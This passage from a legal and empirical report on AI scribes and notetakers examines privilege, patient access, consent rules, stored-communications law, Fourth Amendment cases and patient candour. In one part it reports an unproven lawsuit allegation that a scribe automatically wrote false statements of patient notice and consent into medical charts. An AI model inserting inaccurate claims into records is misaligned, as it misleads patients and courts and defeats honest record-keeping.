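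No court appears to have decided whether using an AI scribe ends this privilege. It probably doesn't if the therapist's clinic uses the scribe under a HIPAA contract. The patient is still talking to a human therapist for treatment, and the vendor works for the clinic, so the therapist's position is close to that of a lawyer with a contracted notetaker. A therapist who uses a free consumer product would have a weaker argument, because an opponent could cite what Judge Rakoff wrote about privacy policies in *Heppner*.

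The recording matters more when an exception applies or the patient waives the privilege. Federal judges disagree about when suing for emotional distress waives it. Some find a waiver in almost any such claim, while others find one only when the patient relies on the therapy itself. If Redmond had lost her privilege in 1996, Allen's family would have received a social worker's notes. If a recording had been stored, they could have played Redmond's own account of the shooting to the jury.

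The family doctor's conversation has less protection. In a federal overtime case, the roofer couldn't rely on a physician privilege to keep her admission from the foreman's lawyer. A state court that recognizes the privilege might not protect the admission either. New York's statute protects information that the doctor needed to treat the patient. Her insomnia clearly qualifies, but a judge could decide that the timesheet details don't. A doctor's handwritten note would probably have mentioned only the insomnia. The scribe's audio contains both, and the foreman's lawyer could ask for the unprotected part.

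California's physician privilege doesn't apply in criminal cases, but its psychotherapist privilege generally does. The same admission could therefore be privileged in a criminal case if a patient made it to a psychotherapist, but not if they made it to a physician.

### Can the patient have the recording?

In Washington State, Gail Renee Raphael asked a court to order the Vancouver Clinic to give her the audio recording of her telehealth visit. During the visit, her doctor had described failed attempts to find her a rheumatologist, and at the end had said she would no longer treat Raphael. The clinic had recorded the visit with DAX, a scribe from an outside company.

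On 7 August 2026, the trial judge in *Raphael v. Mantei* ruled that patients have no right to ambient AI recordings. State law gives patients access to their health information but exempts material that a clinic compiles and uses solely for administrative purposes. The judge held that helping a doctor write a note is such a purpose. Henry reports the ruling for the American Medical Association (AMA) in *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The AMA had joined two state associations in supporting the clinic's position.

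The associations argued that a scribe's recording is like dictation or handwritten notes, a temporary aid that doesn't contain the doctor's professional judgment. The comparison with dictation is imperfect because a doctor dictates a summary in her own words after the patient leaves, while a scribe captures the patient's words too. But a clinic that had to keep every recording for patients to inspect would hold much larger amounts of sensitive audio for much longer, so a breach would do more damage.

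The associations also wanted to protect such recordings from discovery in lawsuits. The judge interpreted only the patient-access law, so the ruling doesn't create a privilege or settle whether an opponent could demand the audio.

Some health systems already tell patients that they won't get the audio. *Consent to Use of AI Scribe*, a form from the California health system Hoag, has patients acknowledge that they will receive only the finished note. A patient who wants a recording will have to make her own, which HIPAA won't cover.

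### What patients allege against Sharp and Sutter

The audio could be the best evidence in a dispute over the note's contents. Jose Saucedo, a patient in San Diego, says his note contains a consent he never gave.

Saucedo saw a clinician at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in July 2025, three months after Sharp HealthCare began using Abridge. He says nobody told him about the recording and that he learned of it from his medical notes. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports that, according to the complaint, the chart contained statements that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". Saucedo alleges that Abridge inserted this wording automatically.

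He also says when he contacted Sharp, the clinic apologised, confirmed the recording and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. The complaint alleges that Abridge's employees could review the audio. Health Exec's *Lawsuit claims clinic used AI to record patient conversations without consent* reports a further allegation that Abridge stored recordings to improve its AI.

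Saucedo filed his proposed class action in San Diego Superior Court in late November 2025. He relies on California's all-party recording law and on the state's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act (CMIA), which restricts the disclosure of medical information without a patient's written authorisation. He wants damages, a corrected chart and an order stopping Sharp from using the tool without proper consent. He estimates in the complaint that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. Sharp has declined to comment on the litigation, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the allegations are true.

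The claim about the chart could matter most, because a clinic would normally use its medical record to prove that a patient agreed. If software adds the same statement of consent to every note, the statement proves nothing, even for patients who did agree. If Sharp's clinicians added it themselves after a conversation, it could be evidence of consent.

In the second case, three patients sued Sutter Health and the MemorialCare system on 8 April 2026 in federal court in the Northern District of California. Their complaint, Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), alleges that clinicians used Abridge to record entire visits without clear notice and sent the audio to outside servers. The patients sued under the recording law, the CMIA, California's unfair competition law and the federal Wiretap Act, and for intrusion on their privacy.

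The complaint is less specific than Saucedo's about what happened to the audio. It alleges "upon information and belief" that Abridge's systems kept or processed the recordings, and that people might have had access to them for purposes such as quality checks and model improvement. Lawyers use that phrase for facts they believe but can't yet document. The plaintiffs didn't sue Abridge or allege a HIPAA violation. A Sutter spokesperson told The HIPAA Journal that the organisation carefully evaluates its technology and follows the law. The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the merits.

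| | *Saucedo v. Sharp* | *Washington v. Sutter* |
|---|---|---|
| Court | California state court | Federal court in California |
| Alleged notice | None before the visit | No clear notice |
| Chart's wording on consent | Allegedly a false statement that he agreed | Not central to the claims |
| Alleged storage of audio | About a month | Outside servers, for an unstated period |
| Decision on the merits | None apparent | None apparent |

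HIPAA doesn't defeat these claims, because states can impose stricter privacy rules, and Alston & Bird calls it "not a complete shield". The firm notes that the plaintiffs consider the recording itself the violation, so a clinic could still lose even if it handled the audio perfectly afterwards. A spouse or carer in the examination room may also need notice of the recording.

The CMIA claims face two obstacles. First, the statute lets clinics share information with companies that process medical data or provide other administrative services for them, which seems to describe a scribe vendor fairly well. Second, after a thief stole a Sutter computer holding about four million patients' records, a California appeals court held in 2014 that patients couldn't collect the statute's $1,000 in nominal damages without showing that an unauthorised person had actually viewed their information. Software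 that processes a recording may not count as such a person. The claim that a clinic recorded patients without consent has neither problem, so it looks stronger.

Similar lawsuits may reach courts in other states. The Pittsburgh case that O’Brien covered also appears to concern Abridge, at Allegheny Health Network.

### How should a clinic ask?

HIPAA doesn't require consent for an AI scribe, so whether a clinic has to ask patients depends on other rules. The American Psychological Association's ethics code has long required psychologists to get permission before recording a patient's voice, and the association's 2025 guidance on AI tells them to explain the tools they use. For doctors, the legal doctrine of informed consent mainly concerns the risks of treatment and so may not cover a notetaking tool, although their ethical duty to be open with patients is broader.

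Illinois has made the stricter approach law for therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, bans therapy by AI but lets licensed professionals use AI for administrative and supplementary work, as The National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) explains. Supplementary work includes preparing therapy notes. If a therapist uses AI for such work and records or transcribes the session, the patient must first receive written notice that the therapist will use AI and for what purpose, and then agree in writing. Accepting general terms doesn't count as agreement, and the patient can withdraw it later.

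NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows clinicians to rely on implied consent, rather than ask for explicit consent, when they use a scribe for a patient's own care. They must still tell patients about the scribe, and they can't assume consent if a patient objects. NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals*, written for staff who manage patient information, requires clinicians to mention the scribe at the start of a session. Once scribes become familiar, it allows clinicians to stop repeating this to patients who already know the technology.

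| | Illinois | England |
|---|---|---|
| Care covered | Therapy by licensed professionals | Health and care generally |
| What the patient hears or reads | Written notice of the AI and its purpose | A spoken notice, with details in a privacy notice |
| If the patient says nothing | The therapist can't use AI to record or transcribe the session | The clinician can go ahead |
| If the patient objects | No AI recording | No AI recording |

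The Illinois rule produces better evidence, since a signed form would settle most of what Saucedo and Sharp are likely to dispute. Patients may still understand little, because the notice has to state the AI's purpose but not how long the vendor keeps the audio or whether it trains AI on the recordings. England relies less on patients' agreement but expects the privacy notice to explain how the scribe processes data, though patients may not read it.

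Neither rule removes the pressure a patient may feel to accept the scribe. Marcucci-Morris says Kaiser trains clinicians to tell patients that the scribe reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families, so refusing feels like making the doctor's job harder. She also says managers recommend Abridge to therapists who are behind on their notes and facing discipline. Kaiser says it records no one without their knowledge and consent.

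Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker at Kaiser, told The Markup about her own appointment as a patient there. Her doctor told her he would be using the scribe, without asking her permission. She hesitated, then refused, and he stopped the recording. She sensed that her refusal had made him uncomfortable, and later changed doctors. The doctor did roughly what the NHS guidance calls for, but an Illinois therapist who did the same would have broken the law before the patient responded.

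## Can police or an opposing party obtain the recordings?

Suppose the foreman sues the roofer for his overtime, and state prosecutors separately start investigating her for wage theft. Both would want the notetaker's transcript of her call with her lawyer. Prosecutors can demand it from the notetaker's provider. The foreman's lawyer can demand it from the roofer or try the provider. Each demand has its own rules, so she could defeat one and another could still succeed in obtaining the transcript.

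### One transcript, three demands

Prosecutors will normally need a warrant to get the transcript from the provider, which means persuading a judge that there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in the roofer's account. Under the Stored Communications Act, a federal law from 1986, they need only a subpoena for her name, payment details and the times she used the service. They can get most other records that don't reveal what anyone said with a court order that requires less than probable cause. Those records might still show that she spent fifty minutes with a lawyer the day after the foreman threatened to sue.

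A judge can forbid the provider to tell the account holder about a warrant for the recording, so she may learn of it too late to claim privilege before anyone reads the transcript. Prosecutors often have a separate team screen seized files for privileged material, but that team also works for the government.

The foreman's lawyer can't get a warrant, but in the lawsuit he can ask the roofer for every relevant document she controls, including a transcript stored on someone else's servers. The Stored Communications Act doesn't shield her from this request because it restricts the companies that store messages, not their customers. If she claims privilege, she generally has to list the transcript and describe it well enough for him to challenge the claim, so he will learn that the conversation was recorded even if he never reads the transcript.

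Civil litigants already use one another's AI conversations. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a teenager, R.K.C., who sued Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over harm he blamed on their platforms. Defence lawyers obtained his ChatGPT history, in which he had asked what his father meant by a remark about a million-dollar settlement. One of his lawyers said the messages didn't affect the outcome.

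The foreman's lawyer could also subpoena the provider. The Act bars the companies it covers from disclosing the content of customers' communications, and it has no exception for civil subpoenas, so courts have usually told litigants to seek the records from the account holder instead. If the Act doesn't cover the provider, a court can make the provider hand over the transcript, like any other company holding someone's papers. The roofer would then have to learn of the subpoena in time to ask a judge to block it, as the New York judge did in *Assini*.

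| Demand | What it takes | Does the Fourth Amendment apply? | How the roofer can use privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors to the provider | A warrant for the transcript, less for account records | Yes | Ask the court to keep privileged passages from prosecutors, if she knows about the search |
| Foreman to the roofer | A request for relevant documents | No | List the transcript and refuse to produce it |
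| Foreman to the provider | A subpoena, if the Act lets the provider answer it | No | Ask the court to block the subpoena |

### Does the Stored Communications Act cover AI listeners?

Congress wrote the Act for early email systems and for businesses that rented space on other companies' computers. It covers services that let people send messages and services that store or process data for the public. A notetaker looks more like the second kind, but the Act protects content held by such a service only if the company isn't authorised to access it for anything beyond storage and processing. A provider whose terms let it train its own models on transcripts may not meet that condition.

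In 2024 the California Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument about social media. Adrian Pina, who was awaiting trial for his brother's murder, wanted the brother's records from Snap and Meta. The court held that the Act didn't apply to the companies, because they could access and use their customers' information for their own business.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that the decision dangerously weakened one of the few federal privacy laws. In a brief, the ACLU of Northern California (2025) argued that the Act protects communications even if the provider also uses them for its own purposes. The California Supreme Court agreed to review the case, so the appeals court's ruling is a weak precedent on its own. If other courts adopt its reasoning, many consumer notetakers and chatbots will lose the Act's protection, and an opposing party will find it much easier to get recordings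 directly from the provider.

It is also unclear whether typing to a machine counts as a communication. Surveillance-law specialists Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell argue that it does, citing the Act's legislative history to show that a prompt can be the "contents" of a communication even when no second person receives it (Stanford Center for Internet and Society [CIS], 2026). This uncertainty affects any questions the roofer later asks the notetaker's built-in chatbot, but not her call, because that was between two people.

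Even a company that the Act covers may voluntarily disclose content in some situations, such as a life-threatening emergency. TechSpot reports that OpenAI contacted the FBI after a Florida user, Darren Zhou, repeatedly described plans to harm a former girlfriend. Police arrested him in May 2026, and he pleaded guilty in August to charges including stalking.

### From bank slips to phone locations

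Prosecutors must also obey the Fourth Amendment. Whether it protects a transcript on a company's servers depends on the third-party doctrine, which began with paper records.

In *United States v. Miller* (1976), federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey business used subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them because he had voluntarily given the information to the banks and taken the risk that they would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the phone numbers a robbery suspect had dialled. The phone company had recorded the numbers for the police without a warrant, but not the conversations.

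In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court in Cincinnati declined to read these two cases broadly, which would have left almost everything online unprotected. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The Stored Communications Act appeared to allow this, because it lets the government use a subpoena or a lesser court order to get some stored content, including messages more than 180 days old. The judges held that the Constitution required a warrant anyway. They reasoned that a bank uses a customer's deposit slips in its own dealings with him, while an email provider carries messages meant for someone else.

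*Warshak* binds courts in only four states, but large providers have since generally insisted on a warrant before handing over content. The judges also wrote that if a provider told its customers it would audit and monitor their email, that might be enough to defeat the expectation of privacy on which the warrant requirement rests.

The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating several Radio Shack robberies had ordered a phone company to hand over seven days of records showing which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was a search. The records revealed far more than bank slips do, and nobody really chooses to share them, because a phone creates them whenever it connects to the network. The Court didn't say whether police could get records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

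The U.S. Supreme Court answered that question on 29 June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*. In 2019 a man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. Police got a warrant that required Google to search its Location History records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. Police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and Google named those three, including Okello Chatrie.

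Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that police conducted a search when they acquired the location data, even though the data covered only two hours and came from Google. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn on Location History, which only about a third of account holders use. Kagan replied that Google had repeatedly pressed people to turn the feature on without telling them how often or how precisely it would track them.

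She also rejected the government's "app-by-app, feature-by-feature" approach to privacy. Almost everything people do on a phone, including sending a Gmail message or adding a calendar entry, requires some kind of opt-in. But people don't share private information in the relevant sense, she wrote, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

Justice Neil Gorsuch cast the sixth vote but would have asked instead whether the data belonged to Chatrie. He thought it did, because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it, and Google called it the user's information in its terms. He compared leaving data with Google to handing car keys to a valet.

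Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would also have held the later stages of the warrant invalid because they let the police decide whose data to pursue. The majority left the warrant's validity to the appeals court.

Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented. Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but thought that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements to Google. In passages that no other justice joined, Alito compared Google to a travel agency that records a client's trips with the client's permission and uses the records in its own business. He wrote that, until at least the late nineteenth century, the client could not have objected to a grand jury subpoena for those records. He also warned that police might soon need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Google searches or Venmo payments.

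### What does Chatrie mean for a stored conversation?

The holding covers only location data, but part of Kagan's reasoning would help the roofer. She compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them. That comparison supports her conclusion only if people already have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their stored emails and documents, which the majority seems to have assumed, though it didn't need to decide the point. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* says the passage lays the groundwork for protecting a broad range of material stored online.

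A meeting transcript fits the comparison well because the roofer can read, search and delete it, much like a document in her account. Those rights would also count in her favour under Gorsuch's property test. Conversations also have a longer history of protection than location data. The modern privacy test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents had recorded calls a man made from a phone booth. It would therefore be odd for the Constitution to protect the record of the roofer's drive to her lawyer's office but not the record of what she said there.

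After *Chatrie*, the government would gain little by arguing that nobody has to use an AI notetaker, because the Court refused to make protection depend on how many people use a feature. The provider's own use of the transcripts may not defeat protection either. The Court protected Location History data even though Google used it to improve its apps.

Prosecutors would do better to point to what the provider told her. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that the decision doesn't settle when someone has "truly shared" information or what kind of consent that takes. Kagan relied partly on how little Google's prompts disclosed. If a notetaker's provider plainly tells users at sign-up that employees will review transcripts and may give them to police, the government has a better case, and it can cite *Warshak*, which left room for that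 argument.

Whom the speaker was addressing also matters. The roofer was talking to her lawyer, and the notetaker's provider was only handling their words, much as Warshak's email provider did. When she asks a chatbot for advice, the company's software answers her, which is a little more like a customer dealing with a bank. If she tells Alexa to order roofing nails, Amazon needs the order to make the sale, so *Miller* may still apply. Gorsuch asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial" for anything people share through apps, but the majority didn't say so in its opinion.

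Kagan's reasoning is less useful for a recording that someone else controls. The audio of the roofer's therapy session is in the clinic's account, where she can't edit it and may not be able to get a copy. Prosecutors could argue that it is the clinic's business record. Gorsuch doubted that Americans expect no privacy in records their doctors hold, but under his property test a court would still have to ask what rights a patient has over the audio. A product the professional has contracted for usually protects privilege better than the client's own, but the client may find it easier to claim Fourth Amendment rights in her own account.

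Those rights also don't cover what private people do on their own. A notetaker might email the roofer's transcript to the wrong person, as Waninger says happened after her dismissal. If that person took it to the police unprompted, the roofer would have no Fourth Amendment grounds to object to the police reading it.

Police may also want to search many people's transcripts at once. In *Chatrie*, they asked Google who had been at a particular place. They could similarly ask a notetaker's provider for every meeting in which someone mentioned a particular company. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says it is still unclear whether any geofence warrant can be valid, and that the ruling may affect warrants for everyone who entered certain search terms. Such a search of meeting transcripts would include conversations between lawyers and clients who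 had nothing to do with the crime.

### Why a Fourth Amendment win doesn't create a privilege

If a court holds that the Fourth Amendment fully protects the roofer's transcript, prosecutors will need a warrant, which they might get if the foreman shows them timesheets that don't match his own records. The foreman's lawyer doesn't need a warrant because the amendment doesn't bind him. Only privilege can keep the transcript from the lawyer, and it could also keep prosecutors from using a transcript they had seized lawfully.

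Proving that a police search was illegal may not keep the evidence out of a criminal trial either. Courts generally admit evidence that officers obtained while relying in good faith on a warrant or statute. Warshak's emails stayed in evidence for this reason, and NC Criminal Law predicts that Chatrie will lose on the same ground.

Lawyers will still cite *Chatrie* in privilege disputes, because a reasonable expectation of privacy matters in both areas of law. Rakoff held in *Heppner* that Claude's user had no such expectation because of Anthropic's privacy policy. But the *Chatrie* majority protected Chatrie's location data even though Google, as Alito pointed out in his dissent, had also told its users that it could use such data for advertising and share it with law enforcement.

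The federal appeals court above Rakoff had already taken a similar view of email in *United States v. Maher* (2024). Google's software had matched a file in Ryan Maher's account to a known image of child sexual abuse, and an investigator opened the file without a warrant. The court held that Google's terms, which said it might review users' content, didn't end Maher's expectation that his email would be private from the government. But it upheld his conviction because the police had acted in good faith.

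*Maher* and *Chatrie* make it harder to argue that a privacy policy destroys every expectation of privacy, but neither overrules *Heppner*. Someone who knows that Google's software scans her email can still reasonably expect the police not to read it, but privilege depends on whether she kept the conversation confidential from outsiders in general. Courts also have a reason to be stricter about privilege, since it can keep evidence out of a case completely, while the Fourth Amendment usually only requires police to justify their search to a judge.

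Even so, a judge might hesitate to rule that the same terms of service leave the roofer's transcript private from the police but not from the foreman. That argument is better for her than for Heppner, because he wasn't talking to a lawyer and the FBI had a warrant.

### What companies have had to hand over

The first well-known dispute over an AI listener's recordings came from Bentonville, Arkansas, where Victor Collins died in James Bates's hot tub in November 2015. Police charged Bates with murder and served Amazon with a warrant for recordings from his Echo. Amazon objected, arguing that the First Amendment protected users' questions to Alexa and its answers. Bates agreed to the release in 2017, so the court never ruled on the objection. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. In 2018 a New Hampshire judge ordered Amazon to produce recordings from an Echo in a house where, according to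 prosecutors, a man had killed two women the year before. Neither case settled how the Fourth Amendment applies to a smart speaker.

Chatbots have since become a more common source of evidence. A Washington Post review, described by TechSpot, found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. That is probably an undercount, because much evidence never becomes public. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in response to government requests, over four times as many as a year earlier. Those accounts are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, but the count excludes conversations that police read directly on a suspect's phone. OpenAI also hasn't said how often it reports users to police on its own initiative.

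One copyright case has exposed far more conversations. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI in Manhattan, and in May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT's output, including chats users had deleted. OpenAI said the order didn't affect its Enterprise customers. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June, inferring that some users might delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyrights.

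In October, Wang ended OpenAI's duty to keep saving new chats. *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* (Willison, 2025) notes that the logs OpenAI had already saved would remain accessible. If a client deleted a conversation about her case that summer, OpenAI may therefore still have had a copy.

In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million anonymised conversations, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports. OpenAI had proposed searching for and producing only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In December Wang refused to reconsider, relying on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order that limits how the news organisations can use the logs.

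Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but the law firm Jones Walker reports that he found that case different because ChatGPT's users "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning for location data in *Chatrie* that June. But Stein was weighing privacy against the need for evidence in a civil case, so *Chatrie* doesn't undo his order.

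Some of the 20 million conversations may contain legal advice that users pasted in. When a court compels someone else to disclose that advice, the client doesn't normally waive privilege, because she didn't choose to disclose it. But to object, she would have to know that her conversation was in the sample.

Chats that reach a court may also become public. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026 to seal all of the killer's ChatGPT conversations, according to The Canadian Press. She ordered their release on 8 December, apart from material such as advice about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it.

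OpenAI had also relied on the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that it had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT. OpenAI had the burden of justifying secrecy, so the finding doesn't rule out that the Act could cover a chatbot. The foreman's lawyer could still cite the finding if he subpoenaed the roofer's chatbot company.

Corley required specific reasons for keeping each part of the record secret. If a judge rejected the roofer's claim of privilege and the foreman's lawyer filed her transcript with the court, the roofer might have to explain which passages should stay sealed and what harm their release would cause.

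## Do clients and patients say less when an AI is listening?

The roofer might never have mentioned the timesheets if she had remembered the notetaker and known how a transcript can reach a courtroom. Critics who say that AI listeners erode professional confidentiality often mean that people tell lawyers, doctors and therapists less when they know or suspect that software is recording them. This is a claim about behaviour. People might say less even if courts protected every transcript, and where legal protections fail, they might still speak freely because they have forgotten the recorder.

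A client who dislikes being recorded can refuse, accept the recording but leave things out, or avoid the professional altogether. Refusing may be less convenient for the professional, but it leaves the client free to talk. Most of the evidence is about refusals, because clinics can count them. Patients who leave something out usually give no sign of it, and those who stay away never receive the clinic's surveys.

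### How many patients refuse?

The most detailed study of consent is *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, from NYU Langone, a large health system in New York. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients who had already had a visit with an AI scribe, and observed and interviewed 18 clinicians. When the patients read a brief description of the scribe, 84 agreed to its use. Only 57 agreed when the description also covered the AI's features, data storage and the companies involved.

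Those patients were answering an online survey for $30, and more than four-fifths had a college education. Patients in an examination room refuse much less often. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente in California, covering more than 2.5 million uses of a scribe, in which fewer than one patient in 200 refused. But Kaiser's patients had to object in person, and as one NYU physician asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" They had also learned about the scribe from a sign or a spoken explanation, which probably told them less than the longer NYU description.

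Doctors also choose whom to ask. Some of the NYU clinicians relied on a "gut feeling" to identify patients who wouldn't like the scribe, and didn't use it with them. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that only 89 of the 141 scribe users in a survey of British general practitioners routinely asked for consent. A low refusal rate therefore partly reflects how little patients were told and which of them were asked.

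Patients who accept an AI scribe may still not want it. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey responses from 2,202 Stanford patients whose doctors had just used one. Nearly three-quarters wanted the doctor to use it again, but 416 did not. A count of refusals would have missed those 416, because their visits had been recorded. The survey didn't ask for their reasons, which may have had nothing to do with privacy.

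Two smaller studies show how much the figures depend on the method. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a palliative care pilot, two trainee doctors asked 21 patients and all agreed. For *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) gave questionnaires to people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. About a quarter of the 54 who answered said they were unlikely to opt in.

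| Patients | Kind of evidence | Refused or didn't want the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente, California | Refusals reported by the health system | Under 0.5% |
| Palliative care pilot | Observed decisions of 21 patients | None |
| British general practice | Doctors' own reports | 10% or fewer |
| Stanford | Survey after a recorded visit | 18.9% |
| NYU Langone, brief description | Survey | 18.4% |
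| English fracture clinic | Survey before a visit | 24.1% |
| NYU Langone, full description | Survey | 44.7% |

### What would patients leave out?

Whether people say less depends heavily on the subject. In the NYU survey, 65 of the 103 patients said a scribe wouldn't change how they behaved at a routine physical examination. But 36 said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health, 42 about sexual health and 53 about illegal activity, the category that the roofer's account of the timesheets falls into.

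Most of the NYU patients also wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. A doctor would struggle to answer that before an appointment, because the risk depends on the state, the kind of case and whether the patient is talking to a physician or a therapist.

At the English fracture clinic, 16 of the 54 patients said they would be less open with an AI listening, while 24 disagreed. The rate was lower than NYU patients gave for any of the sensitive subjects, perhaps because fracture patients have little to hide from a surgeon. Patients in both surveys were predicting their own behaviour, and people are often wrong about what they would do. Someone who says she would never mention drug use while being recorded may mention it anyway when her doctor asks why her medicine isn't working.

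Doctors' accounts are closer to real visits. For *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (2026), Huang, Jelich and colleagues interviewed 17 family doctors around Toronto in late 2024, after shadowing five of them and having the others demonstrate how they used their AI scribes. Seven described patients who seemed to limit what they disclosed, or who wanted the scribe off. One patient agreed to be recorded but later asked the doctor to stop. Another refused to have a sensitive problem recorded, even though the doctor promised to delete the file. The doctor thought this patient didn't want anyone else forming an opinion of him.

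These patients refused openly, so their doctors could respond. The interviews can't show how many others did not object but left out a symptom. Some of the doctors also avoided the problem by not mentioning or using the scribe in visits they expected to be stressful.

There is even less evidence on whether patients avoid care because of AI scribes. One NYU patient wrote, "I would never see a doctor who uses this." Ligia Pacheco, the Kaiser social worker who refused a scribe at her own appointment, had her doctor turn it off, and she later changed doctors. No study appears to have counted patients who cancelled or never booked appointments because of an AI scribe.

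### When the doctor looks up from the screen

An AI scribe may also lead patients to say more. Ten of the 17 Toronto doctors said it helped them listen and engage, because they could face the patient instead of typing. One said that mental health patients "feel they're more heard". Several let patients move freely between topics because they trusted the software to organize the notes. This freedom may help patients bring up subjects they were nervous about.

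Patients report some of the same benefits. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, 27 of 39 patients agreed that their doctor had focused on them more. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* also reports mostly positive experiences among patients and staff in a 16-week trial at an Australian hospital service.

None of these studies measured disclosure. A patient can have her doctor's full attention and still not mention her drinking. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their Stanford survey didn't ask about privacy, trust or communication with the doctor. About 60 per cent of its respondents were 70 or older, and the researchers didn't know how many people hadn't responded.

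Explaining the scribe can also take up some of the time it saves. One Toronto doctor at a walk-in clinic spent two to five minutes explaining it to each new patient, in appointments that lasted 10 to 15 minutes. If shorter explanations also lead more patients to consent, as the NYU results suggest, a busy doctor has a further reason to keep them short.

### Therapists and their clients

A loss of candour would matter most in therapy, but almost all the evidence comes from clinicians. In *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians*, mental health workers said that recording sessions let them concentrate on the client. Psychiatrists in *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* described a similar improvement, as did the people playing their patients. But people playing patients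 have no secrets at stake, so this design can test whether a psychiatrist seems attentive but not whether a real patient would confide in her.

One clinician's experience suggests that clients may not hold back when an AI is listening. In *Determinants of AI Scribe Adoption in Allied Health*, a clinician who treats people with eating disorders expected them to share less and was selective at first about which clients to ask about using a scribe. The clinician found that the scribe wasn't a barrier and concluded that the worry had been their own, not the clients'. Another clinician in the study would probably not use a scribe with patients who have delusions about people listening through devices. Both judgments seem sensible, but the first depends on the clinician noticing what clients left out.

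### Lawyers and people in meetings

The evidence on lawyers is mostly opinion. 2Civility's *When AI Notetakers Enter Your Client Meetings* suggests, without data, that lawyers may be less willing to brainstorm or admit a case's weaknesses when a notetaker is on, and that clients may leave out details their lawyers need. The lawyer Justin Daniels described his own behaviour, telling the Associated Press that he discusses nothing of substance while a notetaker is running. Jeffrey Gifford, a corporate lawyer in San Antonio, protects candour instead by removing notetakers before a meeting begins, and he tells their owners he is doing it, according to The Star's *All those AI notetakers?* (2026).

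No published survey appears to have asked legal clients whether they hold back. The nearest evidence is about ordinary work meetings. In Fellow's *The State of AI Meeting Notetakers 2025*, 84 per cent of respondents said they change what they say when an AI notetaker is present. Fellow sells a notetaker that it advertises as secure, and it doesn't state how many people it surveyed. The question also covers changes that hide nothing, such as not swearing or repeating a deadline so that the software catches it.

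Interviews give a better idea of what people do. In *All of the White People Went First* (2022), an interview study of video meetings, many participants said that being recorded made them more self-conscious. Some turned off their cameras or moved to the text chat, and one also changed their display name. They were trying to stay in the conversation while having less of themselves recorded. A client can't do much of that with her own lawyer, who already knows who she is.

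A promise to delete the recording may help. *AutoMeet* (2025) asked people in automotive engineering whether they would allow recording if the software used it only to write the minutes and then deleted it. The 41 replies averaged 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no). This result may not apply to more sensitive conversations, such as a client discussing a crime.

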